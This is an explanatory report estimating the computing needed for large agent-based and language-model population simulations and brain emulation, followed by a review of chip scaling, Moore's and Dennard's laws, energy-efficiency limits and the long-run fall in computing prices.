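An agent-based model represents each person as a separate program unit, called an agent, with attributes such as age and health and rules for how to act. Researchers have long used such models for epidemics because the program can track who infects whom. Older epidemic models treat everyone in a group as identical and equally likely to meet anyone else in it.

*A Distributed Platform for Global-Scale Agent-Based Models of Disease Transmission* (Parker and Epstein, 2011) describes one of the largest runs, which simulated a flu pandemic among 6.57 billion agents, nearly one for every person then alive. The run took 7.8 hours on four servers with 32 processor cores and used 224 gigabytes of memory. Simulating an outbreak among 300 million agents, about the population of the United States, took roughly twenty minutes.

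The program could handle so many agents because it kept a list of the active ones, those who were infectious or had symptoms, and worked out contacts only for them. Parker and Epstein compare an epidemic to a row of six billion dominoes, in which only a few are falling at any moment. About 2.4 billion agents caught the disease, and each had about 33 contacts or changes of health while active, for a total of 8 × 10^10 events. Updating every agent 100 times a day for six simulated months would have taken 1.2 × 10^14 updates, about 1,500 times the number of events.

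Together, the 32 cores handled about 2.8 million events a second, so each event took one core about 27,000 clock cycles. Deciding whether one person infects another takes far fewer operations than that. The program spent much of its time managing memory and events, and 28 percent on communication between its parts.

Memory was the harder constraint. The most natural way to store an agent in Java takes 49 bytes, or 294 gigabytes for six billion agents, not counting the memory needed to schedule events. Parker and Epstein reduced this to under 6 bytes per agent by storing each attribute, such as age or health state, in its own list and by placing family members next to each other.

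Models of an economy need more computation per agent, because nearly everyone works and spends every day and the program cannot skip most people. They have still reached national scale. Robert Axtell's 2016 model of the American private sector had 120 million agents, who formed about six million firms. For years, the main obstacle to simulating people with rule-based agents has been finding rules that people actually follow, rather than computing power.

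### Agents driven by language models

A language model can replace hand-written rules. Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent had a written description of its character, a record of its past experiences and a plan for the day, and a language model decided what the agent did next. According to their paper, *Generative Agents* (2023), simulating two days took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

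The formula for running a language model also gives the cost of a population. Suppose a million agents each take 100 actions, each action takes 1,000 tokens, and the model has 10 billion parameters:

1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000 × (2 × 10 billion) = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

A hundred H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed would finish this in about 19 hours.

The 1,000 tokens include both the model's input and its output, and the input is usually longer. For each action, the program has to give the model a description of the agent, the agent's memories and what others have done. Contact between agents therefore adds tokens to the estimate. An agent who reads twenty posts of 50 tokens each has already used all 1,000.

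Timings from small experiments are a poor basis for estimating large ones. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a run with 20 agents and 100 steps took 1.5 hours on eight L40S graphics processors, or 12 processor-hours. At that rate, a million agents would take 600,000 processor-hours. The worked example would need about 1,500 hours on the same processors at peak speed. Larger models and longer prompts explain part of the difference, but 20 agents also make too few requests to keep eight processors busy.

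The number of agents in a simulation may also be a poor guide to the computing it needs, because each agent may do very little. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a million users of the social network X on 24 A100 processors within a week. The run covered three hours of simulated time in 60 three-minute steps, and an ordinary user had a 1 percent chance of becoming active at each step. This gives about 600,000 activations, or 0.6 per user. With an 8-billion-parameter model and an assumed 2,000 tokens per activation, the run would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a hundredth of the total in the worked example.

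Two simulations queried a model for every agent. *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took 10 million agents through eight rounds of news about a fictional chemical attack on a subway. In each round, a language model chose one of five responses for each agent. The 80 million calls took 9.56 days. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 million synthetic Chinese households whether they would put off a large purchase or borrow for it, once with a limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. The 24 million choices took four hours on 14 graphics processors.

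Li and colleagues reduced the computing needed by using a model with only 421 million parameters, which scores the available options and writes no text. It read 12.7 billion tokens, or about 530 per choice. This took 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 8 percent of what the processors could have done in that time. An ordinary accounting program then calculated each household's cash and debts for the next twelve months. Using the model only for choices and rules for everything else is an easy way to save computing.

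Other researchers have used their computing to simulate longer periods instead of more people. Agentopia, a 2026 simulation, ran 100 agents for ten simulated years with a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a version with five agents and an 8-billion-parameter model on a single consumer chip. Its three runs covered 50 to 52 simulated weeks, and about a tenth of the activity records contained no response.

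### Sharing answers between similar people

Many people in a simulated population are nearly alike, at least in the few facts that the program holds about them. The program can put them into groups and ask the model about each group instead of each person:

calls per step = groups × answers per group

If the million agents in the worked example are divided into 1,000 groups and the model generates ten answers for each group, a step takes 10,000 calls instead of a million. Each agent receives one of its group's ten answers at random. The total computation falls a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^19 FLOP. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) describes a simulation of this kind with 8.4 million New Yorkers, and warns that such groups may not reflect how much individuals vary.

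The groups also split as agents have different experiences. If there are five options and an agent's next choice depends only on its last one, 1,000 groups can become 5,000 after one round. If it depends on all previous choices, the original 1,000 groups can become 390 million after eight rounds, which is more than the number of agents.

Zheng and colleagues use a more careful form of sharing. At each round, their program sorts most agents into clusters with similar characteristics and asks the model about a few members of each. Each remaining member gets a weighted average of the answers for up to five of the most similar agents. The program asks the model directly about the most unusual agents, who have no close match. It also asks about a random selection of the rest, to measure how far the averages are off and correct the totals. In a test with 10,000 agents, this correction cut the error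 by three quarters without more calls to the model.

For 10 million agents, the method needed 209,900 calls instead of 80 million, a 381-fold reduction. At 26.6 hours, the run was only about nine times faster than the full one, because clustering and bookkeeping now took most of the time. Only 54 percent of agents ended with the same answer as in the full run, although the overall shares of each answer were much closer.

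A simulation can also use responses computed in advance. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) simulated how opinions spread through a network of a billion agents. They collected about 400,000 answers from a language model on each topic, trained a small neural network to imitate them, and stored its prediction for every combination of two personal profiles and two opinions. With 10,000 profiles and three possible opinions, the table has 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3, or 900 million, entries. Each conversation in the simulation is then a single lookup. About 100,000 agents share each profile.

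*GenWorld* (2026), a model of city life, shows how much time can be saved by looking up agents' decisions in a table instead of asking a language model for each one. In a city of 200,000 agents who each make a decision every 15 minutes, the agents make 19 million decisions a day. A language model that answers one request at a time, taking half a second to two seconds for each, would need between four and fifteen months to simulate one day. A desktop processor can look up the same number of decisions in about ten seconds.

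| Run | Agents | What each agent did | Calls to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1 million | Became active 0.6 times on average | About 600,000 |
| Guan and colleagues | 1 billion | Took part in 100 rounds of persuasion | About 400,000 per topic, in advance |
| Zheng and colleagues, full run | 10 million | Gave an opinion eight times | 80 million |
| Zheng and colleagues, shared answers | 10 million | Gave an opinion eight times | 209,900 |
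| Li and colleagues | 12 million | Made two choices | 24 million, to a very small model |

The run with the most agents made almost the fewest model calls. The number of separate decisions a model made and the size of that model are therefore a better basis for comparing such runs than the number of agents.

### A brain for everyone

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the level Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough for matching human task performance, simulating everyone alive in real time would take

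8 × 10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so this is roughly one H100 per person, or eight billion in total. The world's AI chips are probably equivalent to a few tens of millions of H100s, a few hundred times too few. At 700 watts each, that many H100s would also need 5.6 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity output.

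Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain gives 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP/s for the world's 8 billion people. Today's chips would be close to enough at the bottom of that range but would fall short by a factor of tens of thousands at the top.

These figures assume that the chips run at full speed and have enough memory, but the brain-sized simulations suggest that this is unrealistic. CerebroSim ran at 1.1 percent of peak speed. At that efficiency, 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s of useful work would require chips with a combined peak of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP/s. Storing one brain's 10^15 synapses would take 8,000 terabytes, which is the memory of about 100,000 H100s.

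Interactions between people add little to the total at this level, because the data people exchange by speaking, looking and touching is tiny compared with what passes between neurons in a single brain.

### Bostrom's estimate for all of human history

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate the minds of everyone who has ever lived. He wanted to show that an advanced civilisation could afford many such simulations, which was one step in his argument that we may be living in one. His calculation was:

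100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

The lower figure for the brain is Moravec's, from the retina. The upper one comes from counting synapses and how often they receive spikes.

The first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, so the correct range is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. Bostrom gave the result as 10^33 to 10^36, which is too low by a factor of 15 at both ends.

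The error does not affect Bostrom's argument. He compared the total with a hypothetical computer that has the mass of a large planet and performs 10^42 operations per second, and concluded that it could simulate all of human history using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected total, it would need at most 15 millionths of its power for that second. Bostrom noted that his estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion.

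At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the total is 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP. A computer just large enough to simulate today's population in real time would take about 600 years to perform that many operations.

Bostrom's figure covers brains and leaves out most of the world around them. He argued that sensory input would add little, at no more than about 10^8 bits per second for each person, and that the program would need to fill in the surroundings only in enough detail that nobody noticed anything wrong. That might be much harder than he supposed when the simulated people include scientists with microscopes, and his calculation leaves out the computing this would take. The estimate is also for 100 billion human minds of some kind, not for the particular people who lived.

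### How closely simulated populations match real ones

The Smallville study tested whether its agents seemed believable. A hundred people compared answers to interview questions, some given by different versions of the agents and some written by a human. An agent can seem believable without behaving as any real person would.

Park and colleagues next compared agents with real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), they interviewed 1,052 Americans and built an agent from each interview. The main result, as given in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), is that the agents matched the participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the agents would have got 68 percent right,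 not 85 percent.

Basing agents on interviews also increases the computing they need. If a transcript takes 10,000 tokens and the model reads it before every action, the computing in the worked example rises about tenfold, unless the computer stores its work on the transcript and reuses it. Interviewing a million people would be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

Without interviews, models do better on groups than on individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports results for a model small enough to run on a laptop. On questions held back from its training, about 4.5 percent of the answers it predicted for a group would have to move to another option to match the real survey. Using the national result for every group gives an error of 5.6 percent, so the model's separate predictions for each group removed only about a fifth of the error. A low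 error in such a test may mostly reflect how similar the groups are.

Predicting what one household will choose is harder. Li and colleagues tested models on 240,458 answers to questions about household finances. Always guessing the most common answer to each question was right 71.8 percent of the time. Their own small model, trained on 2.9 million similar examples, reached 74.6 percent, but none of the general-purpose language models beat the simple guess. Most of the large models beat it on a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. That score matters for a simulation because a simulated population should include people who give the less common answers.

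These populations often vary too little. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) describes agents' tendency to behave like an average person. In Li and colleagues' large run, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase under both conditions, which is implausible for so many real households.

The wording of a prompt can affect the results more than the policy under study. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues raised both the price of the purchase and the credit limit by half. With the same model and household finances, average spending over the year rose by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

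Language-model agents have reproduced some results of experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Guan and colleagues' agents offered 41 percent on average, within the 40 to 50 percent that people usually offer. However, these experiments are famous, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of them. In a related game about trust, more educated agents sent more money under both language models tested, but the overall amount sent differed between the models.

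Yang and colleagues compared their social media simulation with 198 real cases of posts spreading on X and found an error of about 30 percent. The simulated posts reached about the right number of people, but through shorter chains of reposts. The agents also followed the crowd where people did not. When a Reddit comment started with one dislike, people tended to correct it with likes, while the agents tended to add more dislikes.

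Parker and Epstein expressly did not claim to have validated their flu model, because they were testing the software. Other researchers have compared agent-based epidemic models with real outbreaks. JUNE, a 2021 model of Covid-19 in England, reproduced reported hospital admissions and deaths by region and age. Modellers normally adjust infection rates to fit data from the outbreak, so a match with the same outbreak is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. Such models are also less reliable when people change their behaviour out of fear or boredom, and faster computers do little to fix that.

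### More agents or larger models

Adding agents reduces random error. If a share p of a population holds some opinion, a simulation with n independent agents will typically miss it by

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an evenly divided population, the standard error of the simulated share is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 agents and 0.05 with a million. If the model itself is five points off, adding agents won't correct it. Guan and colleagues ran their billion-agent simulation five times, and the shares holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01 percent. But switching the agents' conversations from Chinese to French shifted the rate at which agents changed their minds by up to 4.7 percentage points. The researchers recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test on real people.

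More agents help when the answer depends on small groups or on how agents interact. A million agents spread evenly over 10,000 districts gives only 100 per district. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments with false posts, agents showed no herding in groups of 100 but clear herding in groups of 10,000. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* notes that simple rule-based agents can outperform language-model agents when population size matters.

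How agents are connected may matter more than how many there are. Guan and colleagues placed the same 1,000 agents in six networks. When agents had few connections, 33 to 39 percent ended up sceptical of the statement under discussion, compared with 49 to 64 percent when they had many.

Larger models are not always more accurate. On a sample of 14,441 of the household answers, Li and colleagues' model of 421 million parameters was right 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run at its low reasoning setting. Versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, given the same training, did equally well. In the European surveys, the laptop model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on familiar kinds of question, with errors of about 6.1 percent for both. On new questions, Opus 5.5 did better, with an error of 3.3 percent compared with 4.7. A small model with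 the right training data is therefore enough for repeating a known survey, and it uses far less computing. A larger model seems worth the extra computing when the questions are new, which is also when researchers have the least data to check it against.

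## Measuring how far chips have shrunk and what limits remain

Many of the simulations described so far would take more computing than anyone can supply today, so a forecast depends on how much further computers can improve. Much of the past improvement came from shrinking transistors, the switches that make up a chip. A voltage on one part of a transistor, the gate, turns the current through the rest on or off. Shrinking transistors lets manufacturers fit more of them on a chip, and until the mid-2000s it also made each one faster and cut its power use.

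### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wrote about the cost of chips in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). A simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each. Beyond some number, so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, it doubled nine times in that decade, so his forecast was too high by about a factor of two.

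*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) breaks down the growth in the number of components on the most complex chips, which had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and cleverer design, such as giving less of the surface to insulation and wiring, for the remaining factor of 100. Designers had little waste left to remove, and Moore thought they could gain at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone gave a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

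Popular accounts often give the doubling time as 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever using. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months gives a 10,000-fold increase, compared with 1,000-fold for doubling every two years.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how transistors could shrink without making chips hotter. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the reasoning. Suppose an engineer divides every length and every voltage on a chip by 1.4:

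- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit in a square millimetre.
- Each transistor switches in 1/1.4 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- The wires are shorter, so their capacitance (the charge they take per volt) falls to 1/1.4.
- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage², so it falls to 1/1.4³, or 36 percent.

The power used per square millimetre then changes by

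transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock rate = 2 × (1/1.4) × (1/2) × 1.4 = 1

The chip has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and runs no hotter than before.

Real chips followed these rules only loosely. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with old equipment. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that power density rose about 30-fold even as voltages fell, mainly because designers doubled the clock rate each generation instead of raising it 1.4-fold.

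Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current flows even below it. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises this leakage tenfold. That figure depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor does not improve it. Once designers could not lower the threshold any further, reducing the supply voltage made transistors slower. From the 130-nanometre generation on, which reached the market around 2001, supply voltages fell slowly or not at all. Under the earlier trend, the 45-nanometre chips of 2007 would have run on 0.45 volts, but even today's chips use about 0.7 volts.

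With the voltage fixed, the formula gives 2 × (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 2, so power density doubles with every generation. If the clock rate also stays fixed, power density rises only 1.4-fold. Manufacturers therefore slowed their increases in clock rates in the mid-2000s. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that decades of Moore's law would have been impossible without Dennard scaling, because the heat would have melted the chips. But transistor counts kept rising for years after voltages stalled, because designers found other ways to limit the heat.

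### How designers saved energy

One way to save power is to replace a fast processor with several slower ones. Suppose a processor at half the clock rate can run on 70 percent of the voltage. Its energy per operation falls with the square of the voltage, to about half. Two such processors match the original's speed on about half the power, if the program can be divided evenly between them. This is why ordinary computers now have many cores and graphics chips have thousands of small arithmetic units.

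Specialised circuits save energy by doing less work around each calculation, but they still have a lot of overhead. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers alone would need.

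Using numbers with fewer bits makes circuits smaller, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs only about 300 transistors.

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading a single bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation. Makers of AI chips reduce the distance data travels by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the processor. A processor running a brain model spends most of its time waiting for scattered data, so closer memory is likely to help more than extra arithmetic units or numbers with fewer bits.

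### What "3 nanometre" means

The name of a manufacturing process, or node, used to match a length on the chip, but in a "3-nanometre" process the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's gate to the next) is about 48 nanometres. Manufacturers mostly kept multiplying the number in the name by about 0.7 each generation, as if the lengths were still shrinking at the old rate. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes the plans of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers. The "0.3-nanometre" name cannot describe a transistor's size, because the repeating unit of a silicon crystal is 0.54 nanometres wide.

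Calculating progress from process names leads to large errors. If the names were actual lengths, going from 3 to 2 nanometres would multiply density by 2.25. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced an increase by a factor of just over 1.15, according to Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*. A new name may not even mean a new process, since Samsung's 2-nanometre process is arguably a renamed version of a 3-nanometre one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

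### Transistor density

The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better measure, but it depends on which circuits the analyst counts. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum estimated this density for several processes with one formula, based on the gate pitch and the height of a standard block of circuitry. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives higher estimates from the analysis firm TechInsights.

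| Process and start of production | Forum estimate (millions per mm²) | TechInsights estimate (millions per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 ("5 nm"), 2020 | 138 | |
| TSMC N3 ("3 nm"), 2022 | 215 | |
| TSMC N2 ("2 nm"), 2025 | 237 | 313 |
| Intel 18A ("1.8 nm"), 2025 | 164 to 185 | 238 |
| Samsung SF2 ("2 nm"), 2025 | | 231 |

The two columns differ by about a third for the same process, so mixing them would distort a trend line. Finished chips are less dense than the figures in either column. The H100, made on a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre.

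According to the forum's figures, TSMC's density rose 1.7-fold between 2020 and 2025, a doubling time of about seven years. The gate pitch did not change between N3 and N2, so the whole gain in that step came from shortening the blocks from 143 to 130 nanometres.

On-chip memory has shrunk even more slowly. Jones gives a density of 25 megabits per square millimetre for the 7-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2018, and SemiWiki reports about 38 for N2. At that rate, density doubles about every twelve years. This matters for brain models because a processor reads data on its own chip much faster than data stored elsewhere.

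TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, should be about 1.2 times as dense as N2, which implies a doubling time of roughly ten years, still slower than the old pace. AI chips do not always get the newest process first. The first 2-nanometre products made in large numbers are phones and laptops (TechInsights, 2026).

### Cost per transistor

Manufacturers make chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, so

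cost per transistor = price per wafer ÷ working transistors per wafer

PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* cites reports that a 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000 and a 3-nanometre wafer costs $20,000. At those prices, the 2-nanometre wafer costs 1.5 times as much but holds 1.15 times as many transistors, so each transistor costs 30 percent more. Jones thinks large customers pay less for both processes. Even so, each transistor costs more if the 2-nanometre wafer is over about 15 percent more expensive than the 3-nanometre one.

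Older processes used to become cheaper with age, but that may also be changing. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* that the increase will cover mature processes too.

Factories account for much of the cost. A factory that makes 50,000 2-nanometre wafers a month costs $28 billion, according to PhoneArena. Spread over five years of full production, that comes to about $9,300 per wafer, before materials, staff or research. Only TSMC, Intel and Samsung can currently make chips at this level. If factory costs rise further and too few customers will pay for the next step, transistors could stop shrinking before they reach physical limits.

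### Energy per operation

The trend in computing per unit of energy is named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he reports that efficiency at full load doubled every 1.6 years over the whole computer age, but only every 2.6 years after 2000, a slowdown he attributes to the end of Dennard scaling. Prieto, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found a doubling time of 2.29 years for supercomputers. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies a doubling time of about two years.

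| Computers | Period | Doubling time (years) | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, at full load | From 1946 | 1.6 | 76-fold |
| All kinds, at full load | After 2000 | 2.6 | 14-fold |
| Supercomputers | 2008 to 2023 | 2.29 | 21-fold |
| Leading AI chips | Up to 2024 | About 2 | About 30-fold |

Koomey also found that efficiency had improved faster in typical use than at full load, because manufacturers had cut the power that idle computers draw. A forecast for a machine that simulates brains around the clock should use the slower full-load trend.

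Most of the recent gain in AI chips' efficiency seems to come from design rather than smaller transistors. Jones multiplied the power savings TSMC announced for each generation from 28 nanometres, which entered production in 2011, to 2 nanometres, and got a total of less than ninefold. At 40 percent a year, efficiency would have grown about 110-fold over the same 14 years, so design would account for a factor of at least twelve. However, manufacturers' figures need checking. TSMC announced a 30 percent improvement from 3 to 2 nanometres, but presented a graph that showed 55 percent. The graph does not appear in the final version of its paper.

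### Forecasts that failed

Engineers have been predicting an end to the shrinking of chips for more than forty years.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | Many engineers doubted that light could print details much finer than a micrometre | Manufacturers used shorter wavelengths and better lenses, and still print with light |
| 1999 | Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* of problems below 100 nanometres with no known solution | Intel sold 90-nanometre chips by 2004 and changed the gate's insulating material in 2007 |
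| Early 2000s | The industry's roadmap had leakage overtaking all other power use in the late 2000s | A 2014 study put leakage at under 2 percent of a processor's energy |
| 2007 | Moore expected a fundamental limit within 10 to 15 years | Density was still rising in 2025, though slowly |
| 2016 | The last edition of the same roadmap had transistors no longer shrinking after 2021 | Gate pitch has hardly changed since, but density has risen |

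The leakage forecast failed because manufacturers redesigned the transistor. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion of the older flat transistors, as many as the H100 has, would leak about 520 watts. The same number of FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, would leak about 0.01 watts.

Roadmaps have also been too optimistic. The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap projected processor speeds of about 11 gigahertz by 2010 and 29 gigahertz by 2016, but today's fastest desktop processors reach only about 6. Intel's 10-nanometre process came about three years late, and in 2024 the company cancelled its 20A process. Samsung introduced a new type of transistor in 2022, three years before its rivals, but so many of the chips were faulty that the new transistor found few uses beyond cryptocurrency mining.

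Not every predicted limit has been wrong. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that some of a transistor's voltages could not keep falling, and about thirty years later this ended the scaling he had described. He had identified a physical quantity that shrinking does not change, whereas most of the failed forecasts assumed that engineers would keep the same materials, tools or transistor design.

### Whether Moore's law has ended

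GameStar's *Ihr habt euer Handy einem Gesetz zu verdanken* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has said for years that Moore's law is dead, while imec has a roadmap for the next 15 years. Huang and imec are mostly measuring different things.

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". By that definition the law has ended, at least for TSMC's processes, because density now takes about seven years to double and wafer prices are rising steeply. Moore's original paper was also about cost.

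People who say Moore's law still holds usually mean that transistor density is still increasing, or they count the transistors in a whole product. NVIDIA's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100 announced two years earlier. But Blackwell joins two large chips, which uses more silicon and power, and each chip has only 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100. Imec's plans include stacking transistors on top of each other, which would raise density without shrinking them.

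Huang prefers to measure whole systems. Exame's *Nvidia quer ser a fábrica da era da IA* (2026) reports his view that NVIDIA's latest generation improved by far more than Moore's law would suggest, judged mainly by the cost of producing a token. Such figures combine gains from chips, networks, software and number formats with fewer bits. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that AI chips have doubled in speed over that interval with the number format held at 16 bits. Huang also has a commercial reason for his view, because customers who can't rely on transistors getting cheaper have more reason to pay for NVIDIA's designs.

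### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that CMOS, the technology in nearly all current chips, could ever reach. They divided the energy of an operation into the part that switches transistors and the part that charges wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range. For example, a 4-bit operation might need between 30 and 3,000 switches, and the supply voltage might be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, which alone changes the energy in the wires 36-fold. Drawing many random combinations of values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. For 16-bit numbers, this is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in each direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to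 1,000-fold.

If efficiency keeps doubling every two years from the H100's level in 2022, chips will reach the central estimate of the limit around 2038, with a range of about 2033 to 2042. A 2022 industry roadmap suggests less room for improvement, because it projects that the gate pitch will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would keep the wires long. But the estimate excludes reversible computing, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory, so switching to any of these could move the limit.

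The thermodynamic minimum is much further away. At the central estimate, a 16-bit operation would still use about 70,000 times the minimum energy for erasing 16 bits. The gap exists because each operation needs many transistors and wires, and each switch needs extra energy to work reliably. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that the energy used per computation could fall by a factor of 10^11. Koomey noted in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that computers had since improved by a factor of less than 10^5.

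The CMOS limit is hardly an obstacle to simulating a single brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip at the central estimate of that limit would need about 3 watts, compared with 700 for an H100 and 20 for the brain. A model with detailed neurons, at 10^21 FLOP/s, would need about 3 megawatts, compared with 700 megawatts on H100s.

With chips at the limit of the technology, simulating everyone alive at 10^15 FLOP/s each would take about 27 gigawatts, the output of about 27 large nuclear reactors. H100s would take 5.6 terawatts. If the chips at the limit reached only 1.1 percent of their peak speed, as CerebroSim did, but still drew full power, they would need about 2.5 terawatts.

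## Measuring how fast computing has become cheaper and more plentiful

Transistor counts show how chips improved, but forecasting when some amount of computing will be affordable requires knowing its price. Economists and AI researchers have measured that price by comparing what machines cost with how fast they run.

### Prices since 1850

The longest record is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), in which the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus and early adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

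No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. He used addition speed for machines up to about 1944, formulas that combine calculating time with memory size and number length for early computers, and suites of test programs for recent ones. Errors could build up across the linked tests, so a colleague checked the result by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the linked tests.

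To estimate the cost of computing, Nordhaus counted interest and depreciation at 10 percent a year each, assumed each machine was used for 2,000 hours a year, and added running costs. After adjusting for inflation, a calculation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand. Nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, when relays and vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical parts, though the data are also consistent with a break slightly earlier or later.

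Nordhaus gives logarithmic growth rates, which are easy to misread. On his scale, 69 percent a year means doubling every year. With rates written as fractions, the conversion is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ logarithmic rate = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Annual growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | Over a century |
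| 1945 to 1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995 to 2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years |

The growth rate of computing per dollar varied greatly from decade to decade. From 1985 to 1995, extending the trend of the previous ten years would have given ninefold growth, but the actual growth was about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown, and his two methods give different dates for when it began.

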